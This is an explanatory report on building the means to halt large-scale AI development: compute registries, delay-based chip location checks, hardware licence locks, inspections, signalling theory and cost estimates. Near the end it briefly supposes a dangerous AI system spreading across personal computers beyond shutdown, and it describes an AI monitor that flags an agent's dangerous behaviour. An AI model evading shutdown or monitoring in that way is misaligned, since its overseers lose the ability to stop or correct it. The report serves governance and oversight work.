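# Building the means to halt AI before any pause is agreed, as a costly signal of readiness

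## The proposal and the theory of costly signals

Halt infrastructure means the registries, tracking, hardware locks, inspectors and legal powers that would let a state stop large-scale AI development quickly. Several groups want governments to build it now, before any country has agreed to stop. The idea reached a wide public on 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down. Nolan (2026) reported on the letter the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and by 2 August it had 1,324 signatories (Willison, 2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed it.

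The letter's signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, with AI systems building better AI systems. Progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said society may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow everyone at once. So they asked the US government to support joint work between countries on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier".

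Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted and endorsed the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. He stressed that the signatories want preparation and ask for no change of pace today. He thinks this is why so many people could sign, since someone who sees no case for slowing now can still want the means to do it later. The signatories were still a small minority of the workforce, about 4 per cent of staff across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and nearly 10 per cent at Anthropic, by a rough count he quotes. OpenAI and Anthropic also backed the letter as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked with the White House about building such tools, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

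### The case for building early

Barnett and Scher (2025) had asked for much the same thing a year earlier in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Both are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley whose staff regard human extinction as a likely result of the present course of AI development. Barnett and Scher call the technical, legal and institutional machinery for halting AI on demand an "Off Switch". They favour a worldwide halt lasting years or decades, but since most of the world does not agree, they mainly ask that humanity keep the option open.

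In September 2025, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues proposed a "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. The button would restrict access to compute, the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI systems. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who include a member of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause, aim to show what a pause would require. They do not assume that the political will for one exists. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contains a narrower version of the idea, a project inside one of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories to develop ways of checking whether countries comply with a treaty restricting powerful AI.

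One reason to build the means to halt AI before any pause is agreed is that governments may have to act quickly in a crisis. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe a "last-minute wake-up", in which world leaders take no serious steps until AI is very advanced and has already done substantial harm. Those leaders would need to know at once where the chips are, who is running them and how to make them stop. The three researchers judged that some of the relevant tools, such as chips that securely report their own location, had not reached even a working prototype in 2025. Barnett and Scher list among their open research questions whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so, and under what powers. Micah Carroll of OpenAI gave a similar reason for signing the 2026 letter: governments may urgently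 want a slowdown, and it is prudent to prepare to act at short notice.

The other reason is that chips are getting harder to locate. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that most AI computing power now sits in relatively few large data centres, and that a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. A government that started a register today would have fairly few places to visit. But smuggled chips leave no formal record, and sales to many small buyers scatter the rest. Barnett thinks a wide spread of chips might be impossible to reverse in practice. The stock is also growing fast. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) cited forecasts that it would rise tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

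Two other factors make the search harder. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three to sixty each year, according to estimates that Barnett collects, so smaller and smaller groups of chips matter. Also, training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. If authorities wait until a dangerous model exists, they may therefore have to watch almost everything rather than just large facilities.

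Barnett makes a stronger case for starting a register sooner than for any particular date. Chips are easier to spread than to gather up again, which by itself favours an earlier start. But Barnett concedes that nobody knows how much spread would be too much, so it is unclear how soon the register is needed. Out of caution, he concludes that governments should act before the evidence is clear. Someone who thinks dangerous systems are decades away could accept all of his reasoning about chips and still see no hurry.

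The case for preparation does not depend on MIRI's pessimism. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined the employees' letter in a 2026 report and was much less alarmed about the risks. Its researchers hold that nobody should slow AI progress lightly, since a slowdown might delay cures for diseases, among other things. They still recommended 23 preparatory measures, including a consortium to develop verification technology, meaning ways for one party to check how another uses its chips. They argue that this would make a better agreement possible. Governments that wanted a reliable deal today would have to use large-scale inspections or shut data centres down, but with better tools they could limit the most dangerous work and let the rest continue. By IFP's optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of this problem.

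### Ability and intent

The discussion so far has concerned whether a state could halt AI if it chose to. A separate claim is that building the infrastructure early shows rivals that the state is willing to halt. Ability and willingness are easy to confuse because the same registry and inspectors are involved in both. But a government can have all the tools for a halt without wanting to use them, or want a halt without having the means to carry it out.

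A rival deciding whether to stop its own programme has to ask whether the other side is able to halt and whether it is willing to. If the other side cannot enforce a halt on its own companies, its promise is worth little, even if sincere. If it can enforce one but would rather pull ahead once the rival has stopped, having the means to halt, such as a good registry, does not reassure the rival.

The proposals just described favour building the means to halt AI because it would make a halt possible. The employees wrote of an option, IFP of "option value", Barnett of preserving "optionality", and Al Ramiah and colleagues of what a pause requires. None of them argues outright that building the infrastructure would convince a rival government of the builder's good faith, though some come near it. Carroll spoke of building "the trust and infrastructure" for a slowdown, without claiming that the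 infrastructure produces the trust. Barnett recommends that the United States and China tell each other where their major data centres are, as a diplomatic foundation for later verification. Barnett and Scher come closest, calling a halt that the United States imposed on itself a "clear and costly signal" that it takes the risks seriously, one that might make international agreements more likely. But the signal they describe is the halt itself, and a country that has only built the means to halt has not yet given anything up.

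The closest work to the claim about intent is on signalling between states. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, examines how governments and companies can credibly reveal what they intend to do with AI, and some of the measures it lists overlap with halt infrastructure. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) applied the same theory to a different promise, that the United States would not use very powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries, and were doubtful about several kinds of signal.

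The two claims are also in some tension. Barnett recommends his measures partly because they would impose "relatively small costs today", and IFP chose measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks never appear. These are sensible reasons for a legislature to fund the measures, but they weaken the case that the spending would prove something to a rival, since on the standard theory a signal is believable because it costs the sender something.

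### Why a rival discounts words

The theory starts from the fact that governments cannot directly observe each other's intentions. Scholars of international relations call a state's hidden preference its *type*. For a halt, the two types that matter are a pausing state, which would honour a mutual halt, and a racing state, which would exploit one by continuing while its rival stopped. The rival has to infer the state's type from its speeches, budgets and buildings.

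Speeches are poor evidence of a state's type because both types have reason to make the same ones. A pausing state says it is ready to halt because it is, and a racing state says so because a rival that believes the claim may slow down, giving the racing state a lead. Suppose the rival starts out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that it faces a pausing state. If it then hears a declaration that either type would certainly have made, it should still think 30 per cent. Statements that cost nothing to make are called *cheap talk*, and Patell and Guest treat private diplomatic assurances as the standard case. They accept that officials who stress the same aims consistently over a long period may shift a rival's estimate a little. But the higher the stakes, the less weight a careful government will put on such assurances.

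To be believed, the pausing state has to do something that a racing state would not find worth doing. If only one type sends a signal, the signal *separates* the types and the rival learns which one it faces. If both send it, they *pool* and the rival learns nothing new. The idea came to international relations from economics, where Michael Spence developed it in the 1970s. Cost matters because a cost that only one type will bear can show the rival which type it faces.

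The usual models treat a government's type as fixed. Patell and Guest point out that governments change leaders and leaders change their minds, so a rival may judge today's government correctly and still be wrong about the next one.

### Four kinds of cost

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) drew the basic distinction between two ways leaders can make their intentions believable. They can sink costs, which means doing something expensive now. Fearon's example is mobilising troops, whom the state has to move, feed and equip whether or not a war follows. A government that cared little about the dispute might not go to the trouble. Leaders can instead tie their hands, which means arranging to suffer later if they go back on their word. A president who makes a public commitment and then abandons it has to face the voters. Fearon called these later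 penalties audience costs, and in his model leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs.

Sunk-cost signals and tying hands differ in how they affect the sender's later choices. A sunk-cost signal does not make keeping the promise more attractive, because the money is already spent. It can only reveal what kind of state was willing to spend it. Tying hands adds a penalty for breaking the promise. A government that keeps its word never incurs that penalty, so it may lose nothing by sending the signal.

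Fearon recognised that few real actions are purely one or the other. Mobilising troops costs money, but it also improves the chances of victory and so makes fighting more attractive.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020; journal version 2021), Quek observed that Fearon's two mechanisms differ both in when the sender bears the cost, now or later, and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does afterward. These differences allow four combinations, of which earlier scholars had named only two.

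One of the missing two is the *installment cost*, which the sender must keep paying in future whatever it does. Quek's example is an American nuclear base on an ally's soil. Building the base is a sunk cost, while guarding it, staffing it and maintaining the weapons are installment costs. Quek estimates the upkeep of one such base in Europe at about $260 million a year. The other is the *reducible cost*, which the sender pays at once but partly recovers if it does what it signalled. Quek's example is bomb shelters, which are expensive in peacetime and may do little to win a war. But a state that has built them loses fewer civilians if it does go to war, which makes its threat to fight more believable.

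Quek's warning about installments applies directly to registries and inspectors. Some future costs are inescapable, for instance when dismantling something would cost more than maintaining it. Others last only as long as the sender keeps paying, and a rival has to guess whether it will. An inspection agency funded by an annual budget is of the second kind, because a new government could close it within a year. Quek suggests that such installments may need a hand-tying promise behind them before anyone takes them seriously.

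Fearon and Quek wrote mainly about threats, where the sender wants a rival to believe that it will fight. Patell and Guest adapt the theory to a state preparing for a halt, which wants a rival to believe that it will hold back. In this version, tying hands means raising the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint, and a reducible cost is one that the sender recovers by keeping that promise.

CSET's researchers sorted AI measures into the same four boxes.

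| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Does the bill depend on later conduct? | AI measures that CSET puts here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At once | No | Licensing and registration rules for AI algorithms; large investments in test facilities |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it falls due if the sender breaks its word | Policy statements; votes in international bodies; public promises to test AI models |
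| Installment cost | Later, once or in a stream | No | Sustained verification of AI systems; accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible cost | At once | Yes, the sender recovers part by keeping its word | More interpretable AI models; commitments to help develop AI investment standards; alternative design principles |

Registration rules, test facilities and chip accounting all closely resemble parts of halt infrastructure, so CSET's work is the best available starting point for the claim about intent. However, CSET had in mind the registration of algorithms, whereas a compute registry would record who owns advanced chips and where they are. Its three case studies covered military AI, the promotion of democratic values and companies' releases of language models, so none tested whether a rival would take chip accounting as a sign of willingness to stop. CSET also defines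 a costly signal as one for which the sender pays a price if it backs down. This definition fits tying hands but not sunk costs, which the sender bears whether or not it backs down. CSET concedes in its *Summary of Decoding Intentions* that signals can be noisy and can confuse some recipients.

In CSET's scheme, setting up a compute registry would be a sunk cost and running it an installment cost. Both are among the kinds of cost that Patell and Guest trust least as proof of restraint, because the sender pays the same whether or not it later keeps its word. A state with aggressive plans may therefore think the money well spent.

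Quek's account allows a more hopeful reading. A cost can be reducible because it is a prepayment. A state that buys weapons before a war, for example, has that much less to buy when the war comes. Similarly, a state that intends to honour a halt will eventually need trained inspectors and a registry of every advanced chip in the country, so whatever it spends on them early it saves later. A state that intended to keep racing would save nothing this way unless it had another use for the registry.

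## What would be built, and how it would enforce a halt

Plans for a halt mostly work through chips, because chips are the ingredient of AI that officials can most easily count. Companies also need data and algorithms, but *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that it is easier to place checkable controls on a physical object. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises governments to track the chips themselves rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Companies are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a search for giant buildings could miss a project spread across many small ones.

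### The compute registry

A typical entry in a compute registry might list a chip's serial number, its buyer and the country or site where it runs, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a much fuller specification. It is a draft treaty, written at MIRI as an example of what the United States and China could sign. Each country would list every cluster with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, recording the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers, and how they are connected. Governments would have 120 days to submit the list, would update it at least every 90 days and would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would stay on the list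 until officials had certified its destruction, so that nobody could remove working chips from the list by claiming they were broken.

The draft sets its cut-off at 16 chips based on how long illegal training would take below that number. Running at half their top speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations, which the draft treats as harmless with current methods. They need about two years to reach 10²⁴, the level above which the draft bans training.

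Owners would supply most of the entries, and officials would compare them with the sales records of chip designers, server makers and distributors. The comparison gets harder further down the supply chain because NVIDIA sells some chips directly, but others pass through server builders, a few large distributors and a scattered network of small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think it would not be feasible to trace every chip through that network.

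Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking random samples of chips. Officials would pick serial numbers from the registry and ask the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. If a chip failed to arrive, an investigation would follow. They expect the burden on owners to be small, since data centres replace faulty chips anyway. One American supercomputing centre replaced about nine in every 2,000 chips a year.

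With a good registry, an authority knows whom to send an order to and can see when declared and sold quantities disagree, but the registry cannot stop a chip from running. Its main weakness is the chips that companies sold before it opened. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes these as a challenge, though officials might be able to trace many of them afterwards. Waiting for new chips to outnumber the old ones would not solve the problem. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how many chips escape monitoring, not on their share of the total. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips could train the same model whether it was 10 per cent of the world's stock or 1 per cent.

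### Location verification

Location verification tests whether a chip is at its registered location. Most proposals use the travel time of a message rather than satellite positioning. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite signals are not secure enough against forgery and often cannot get through data centre walls.

The method needs "landmark" servers at known places. A landmark sends a message to the chip, the chip replies using a secret cryptographic key that proves its identity, and the landmark measures the delay. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres in a millisecond. IAPS therefore gives the formula

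D = 200 × T

where T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds and D is the greatest possible distance in kilometres.

Suppose a company has registered a chip in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark in Singapore gets the chip's reply after 6 milliseconds. The one-way time is 3 milliseconds, so the chip must be inside a circle around Singapore with a radius of 600 kilometres. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, but not on the Chinese island of Hainan, almost 2,000 kilometres away, because a signal would need about 20 milliseconds to get there and back. Measurements from other landmarks give more circles, and the chip must be where they all overlap.

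A short delay proves that a chip is near, but a long one is inconclusive because internet traffic seldom takes the direct route. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 kilometres to cover a distance of 7,500. Landmarks therefore have to be fairly close to the chips they check, or the circles of possible locations become too wide to rule anything out.

Recent tests suggest that the method can at least tell most countries apart. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) used a network of 167 landmarks to place one older NVIDIA chip within 270 kilometres of its declared site, and rejected all 11 false locations tested. It also placed a newer chip to within 44 kilometres. The chips were rented and their hosts cooperated, which made them easier to locate than chips a government is trying to hide.

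An authority could use a failed check to decide where to send inspectors. If the chips also had locks, the authority could restrict any chip whose position it could not confirm. But the check works only while a chip has power and a network connection, so it cannot locate chips in a warehouse or in transit. It also depends on the chip's key staying secret. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes recognising each chip by small physical differences instead, a method that matched chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small trials. Even a perfect location check would not show what a chip was computing.

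### Hardware locks

A hardware lock lets an authority stop a chip without visiting it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a basic version in 2024, which Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* summarises. To run, each chip would need a valid "operating license", a digitally signed permission that expires after a set period. Before it expired, the owner would apply for a new one, and the authority would grant it if the owner had kept the rules. The chip would check the new licence's signature and keep running. Without a new licence, it would slow down or stop.

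Under this arrangement, chips stop unless the authority renews their licences, so it can halt them without sending each one a command. The length of the licence determines how quickly they stop. If licences lasted 30 days and expired evenly through the month, half the chips would stop within 15 days and the rest within 30. Shorter licences would stop the chips sooner, but would also leave every data centre more exposed to a fault at the licensing office.

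Several governments could share control of the licences. Scher and colleagues mention a system in which new chips would need approval from more than one country to keep running, so if a country quit the agreement, the others could disable its chips. They left this out of their draft, which includes only milder deterrents.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are more ambitious than a plain licence, which only switches a chip on or off. A flexHEG could block a large training run while still letting the same chip serve customers with an existing model. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip, for instance in a casing that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, which inspectors would compare with the work the operator had declared. It could also control which other chips the AI chip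 exchanges data with. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the device could also work out its location and report only that it was in a permitted area.

Neither kind of lock is ready to withstand attacks by a hostile government. CNAS thinks that existing technology would need hardening against sophisticated attacks, and that countries would have to coordinate to ensure all leading chips had the locks. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one form of flexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on chip-based controls and thought the most relevant estimate was two to five more years.

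Trust between countries is also a problem. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. A government asked to accept a foreign lock therefore could not be certain that the lock had no other function. NVIDIA, which designs most of the world's AI chips, has told customers that its products contain no "kill switches and backdoors", according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*.

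### Inspecting data centres and chip factories

Inspection needs the least new technology. In Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the company first sends inspectors its inventory, a plan of the racks and the delivery records. The inspectors then visit, compare a random sample of serial numbers with the inventory, check that the machines work and take dated photographs. If they find a discrepancy, the authority can demand an explanation, send the inspectors back or begin enforcement.

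Inspections can fail if inspectors are not sceptical enough. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and alleged that the scheme included deceiving on-site inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald cite an earlier failure in Iraq, where International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors concentrated on facilities that Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s.

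Undeclared sites are therefore the greatest difficulty, especially small ones. Scher and colleagues consider data centres with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters below 100 could be quite difficult. Much of the difference comes from electricity use. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Even a bunker with its own generators would leave traces. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, estimates that 10,000 advanced chips running on diesel would need about one tanker of fuel every day.

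Inspectors can leave instruments behind to monitor what declared chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes power sensors, and devices that log a random sample of the data passing between servers. Another option is to slow the links between chips, because training a model across many chips requires them to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The groups could still run existing models but could not efficiently train a new one together.

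Inspectors at chip factories would count chips during production and follow each one to a declared data centre. They would have few places to watch. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of a critical machine for printing them, and two or three firms dominate the special memory the chips need. Under the draft agreement, any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they could. China's growing domestic supply chain makes monitoring harder, because inspectors would need Beijing's consent to work there.

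### How ready the tools are

In July 2025 Barnett and colleagues graded the technology behind dozens of such measures. "High" meant that no technical hurdle remained, "medium" meant that the measure still needed significant effort, and "low" meant that it had no working prototype or that important details were undefined.

| Measure | Grade in July 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking shipments through makers and distributors | High | Avellar and Grunewald are still proposing a central US registry |
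| Location checks built into hardware | Low | A basic prototype works on H100 chips, and NVIDIA is developing its own version |
| Monitoring or control through hardware | Low | CNAS's licence is still a proposal, and its security needs hardening |
| Inspecting data centres | High | Established, but it takes many staff |
| Inspecting chip factories | Medium | No treaty provides for it |

Barnett and colleagues gave a grade of "high" to shutting down a chip factory and proving it, but only "medium" to inspecting one that is still working. Satellite pictures and electricity use can show that a factory is idle, but someone has to examine the chips to show that a working factory makes only permitted ones.

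Location checking has advanced the most since 2025. Avellar and Grunewald report that engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100. NVIDIA has confirmed that it is developing software that works on the same principle, reportedly starting with its Blackwell chips. NVIDIA presents the software as a service that helps data centres manage their equipment, and owners can decline it.

Avellar and Grunewald rate delay-based checking as highly effective at making smuggling more expensive for companies and criminals, which a tool can do without being impossible to evade. Barnett and colleagues gave it a low grade a year earlier, but they had in mind a halt that a major government might try to break. The prototype settles whether the idea works at all, but not whether it would hold against a state's intelligence services.

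A high grade also doesn't mean that anyone is doing the work. The United States faced no technical obstacle to tracking shipments in 2025, but it still has no complete list of its chips.

### What existing hardware allows

Harack and colleagues asked which international agreements countries could verify now and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. They concluded that countries could already verify agreements to pool resources for a common project, but would need the five years to be able to verify rules about what data centres compute. They rated a system to detect and respond to emergencies involving AI computations "no" for today and "maybe" for five years from now.

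The researchers based these conclusions on deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers could train models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that better methods would quickly reduce the number of chips needed, and that some of the computing would involve military secrets. A verification system that works under those conditions should also work under easier ones. But the five-year forecast depends on governments making the effort, and the researchers found many unanswered questions about the cost and difficulty of verification at scale.

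The preferred design lets a country prove what its chips have done without revealing its secrets. While a chip runs, the system produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters computed from the data that doesn't reveal it. The inspecting and inspected countries jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. The inspected country later supplies the real data there, and the commitment proves that nobody has altered it. Agreed software then checks whether the work broke any rule, and only the result leaves the building.

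The commitments could come from "confidential computing" features that some leading chips already have, or from new devices on the network cables. Harack and colleagues think engineers might be able to build and install devices outside the chip in as little as several months of focused work. New features inside chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and replace much of the world's stock.

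A complete stop is much easier to verify than a selective one, because inspectors only need to see that the chips have no power. To verify that a data centre is running old models but not training new ones, they need to know what its chips are computing. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement relies on this difference. Inspectors would at first have continuous access to declared sites, helped by cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Wherever the agreement's technical body judged that these methods gave too little assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. More chips could return to permitted work as verification improved.

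Governments could enforce a halt with today's hardware, but it would be blunt, as IFP argued. It would idle many chips that were doing nothing dangerous and require foreign inspectors inside some of each country's most commercially and militarily sensitive buildings.

### Official powers in December 2026

No government has yet assembled these tools into a means of halting AI. The closest the United States has to a chip authority is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls. Avellar and Grunewald describe it as having a relatively small budget and outdated technology. BIS holds licence applications and export filings, which show how many chips companies have shipped but not which chips are in a given building today. Only one special class of approved data centres must keep inventories and report on them every six months. The Chip Security Act, a bill before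 Congress, would require location checks on exported chips but not on chips that stay in the country.

American AI companies have also made voluntary promises under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Auditors might notice a company breaking its own rules, but a voluntary audit gives no official the power to close a data centre.

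Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, 2026). These powers apply to models and the companies that supply them. The Commission could keep a dangerous model off the European market, but that would not stop a company from training it in Texas. Some lawyers also argue that the law's research exemption covers the testing of unreleased models.

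Companies have their own ways to stop AI systems. Axios reports that OpenAI is building a system in which an AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour by an AI agent. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Such a system could stop one dangerous agent, but it would not stop the company from training the next model, and it leaves the decision to pause with the company.

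### One halt order, with the tools and without

Suppose the United States and China agree to stop all training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and that both already have the tools.

The halt order needs a legal basis, which legislators would write in advance. The draft agreement lets the head of its technical body tighten the training limits immediately in an urgent case. The change expires after 30 days unless the United States and China both agree to extend it, and either can veto it sooner.

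Officials then search the registry for every cluster large enough for a forbidden run and send the order to the operators the same day. The operators save their work and end any such runs. On chips with flexHEGs, a new rule blocks large training runs but allows other work. On chips with simpler locks, the authority refuses new licences to any operator that ignores the order, and those chips stop when their current licences run out.

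Meanwhile, landmark servers confirm that the chips are still at their registered sites, and sensors on the power supply and network cables show whether the pattern of work has changed. Inspectors visit a sample of sites and any site with odd readings. The draft suggests placing each cluster where inspectors can reach it within 12 hours from an international airport. Each government also compares the results with its own satellite images and intelligence, because neither will rely on a list the other has compiled.

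Officials can confirm the shutdown once they have matched every registered chip to a site where it is either off or doing permitted work. They could still miss chips that were never registered, but there should be few of these if record-keeping began early.

Suppose the two governments reach the same agreement with only what exists in December 2026. Lawyers would first have to establish who can order the halt and under what law, which Barnett and Scher list as an open question for the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could take control of chips through its constitutional power to acquire private property for public use, if it paid the owners.

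Officials then have to find the chips. They already know where the largest data centres are, or could find out within days or weeks. To find the rest, they would demand sales records from NVIDIA and its distributors, study electricity use, question the technicians who build data centres and offer rewards to informants. The draft allows 120 days for finding the chips and gathering them into declared sites, and notes that moving them might require new buildings.

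Today's chips run without a licence that an authority could withhold, so operators have to shut them down by hand. If an operator refuses, the authority has to send people to the site or cut its electricity. Inspectors cannot yet reliably distinguish forbidden training from other work on a large scale, so many data centres would have to shut down completely, including some that serve hospitals and businesses. The authority would then need guards or cameras on site to make sure nobody switched the chips back on.

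Even so, the largest sites might be shut down within weeks. The smaller ones could take months, and meanwhile neither government would know how many chips the other had failed to find or chosen not to declare. A dangerous AI system that had already spread beyond data centres would be even harder to stop. Barnett and colleagues consider it unclear whether anyone could shut down a system running across large numbers of personal computers, even with a registry.

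## What the capacity costs and who pays

Published cost estimates cover separate pieces of halt infrastructure, and most come from work on the narrower problem of stopping chip smuggling to China. Smugglers are easier to catch than a government that has decided to cheat, so these figures are closer to a minimum than to a likely price.

### Estimates for each tool

The nearest official figure for the cost of a compute registry is in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). CBO expects the bill, which covers only exported chips, to require 10 more full-time staff at BIS, the export control agency, at an average of $240,000 each. That comes to $2.4 million a year, or $12 million between 2026 and 2031. The staff would write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. The estimate does not include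 the extra work of listing every advanced chip inside the United States.

*Report evaluating an AI chip registration policy*, written before the 2024 US election, warned that BIS might not be able to enforce a registration rule without new money, which usually requires an act of Congress. The Trump administration has since requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think the agency would still be short of resources even with the full amount.

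A network for location checks looks cheap. IAPS estimated in 2024 that several dozen landmark servers would be enough for the whole world, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At the top of those ranges, 50 servers would cost $150,000 to set up and $325,000 a year to run. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives a higher estimate, which it credits to IAPS, of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

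The cheaper network only has to show that a chip is outside a few restricted countries. An owner with enough skill could manipulate signal timing to make a chip appear to be somewhere else. To make that harder, the authority would need several landmarks around each city of interest, which IAPS expects to raise the cost significantly.

Grunewald gives the most detailed estimate of inspection costs in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*. He proposes that importers of AI chips hire private auditors, whom BIS would accredit and supervise. About 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of discovering within six months that someone had diverted a given chip. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005 per cent of the purchase price. These figures imply that a chip costs about $50,000 and an inspection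 about $3,000. BIS would need 6 to 14 staff to oversee the auditors.

Taking six months to find a diverted chip is too slow for a halt, however. By the calculations in MIRI's draft treaty, 1,600 H100 chips running at half speed could complete a forbidden training run of 10²⁴ operations in about a week. To have the same chance of finding a diverted chip within a week, inspectors would have to make 26 times as many visits. If each visit still cost $3,000, inspections would cost about $65 million a year per million chips, which is still only 0.13 per cent of what the chips cost.

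The biggest gap in the estimates is the cost of the hardware lock. Neither CBO nor IFP gives a figure for redesigning chips to include one, and IAPS treated the details of locking as out of scope. Major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years, according to Transformer, which suggests that the redesign would be expensive. The lock would also add to the cost of every chip. If, for illustration, it added 1 per cent to a price of $50,000, fitting it to a million chips would cost $500 million, far more than inspecting them.

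### Staff and research

The largest budget IFP gives for a government body is at least $84 million a year, with 184 staff, for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main office for testing advanced AI. CAISI now has about $15 million, and the administration has requested $27 million for fiscal year 2027.

Very little of the $84 million would pay for the means to halt AI. IFP's earlier costing of the centre assigned $24.6 million to developing tests and standards, $13.7 million to running the tests and following AI progress, $10.2 million to sharing results and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million to bringing technical experts into government. The rest would cover computing, outside contracts, management and other overheads. A better-staffed CAISI could help a government judge whether a halt was needed, but other agencies would still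 have to find the chips and stop them. IFP calls $84 million a minimum and expects managing a coordinated response to automated AI research to cost substantially more.

IFP prices some parts of verification research but gives no total. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and a good cluster for testing prototypes perhaps tens of millions. IFP also wants a pilot data centre in which outsiders could verify all the work, but does not estimate its cost. The closest comparison is a facility designed to protect AI models from theft, which the research organisation RAND estimated would cost $37 million to $50 million as a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million at full scale. IFP wants the two facilities kept separate because some verification equipment could give thieves new ways in.

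The National Science Foundation has also set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for its X-Labs programme, which funds research organisations that tackle problems too expensive for university laboratories. IFP suggests that some of this could go to verification. The programme covers many other fields, so verification's share is hard to estimate from the total.

In the table, a recoverable cost is one the payer could partly get back by selling the equipment or using it for something else.

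| Item | Estimate | Kind of cost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute registry | None for a full registry; CBO's nearest figure is $2.4 million a year | Recurring | Treasury; chipmakers and sellers supply the records |
| Location network | Under $1 million over several years (IAPS), or $2.5–12.5 million a year (Transformer) | Mostly recurring | Undecided: treasury or chipmakers |
| Redesigning chips for locks | No figure from CBO, IFP or IAPS | One-off for each design, plus a cost per chip | Chipmakers, and data centre owners through higher prices |
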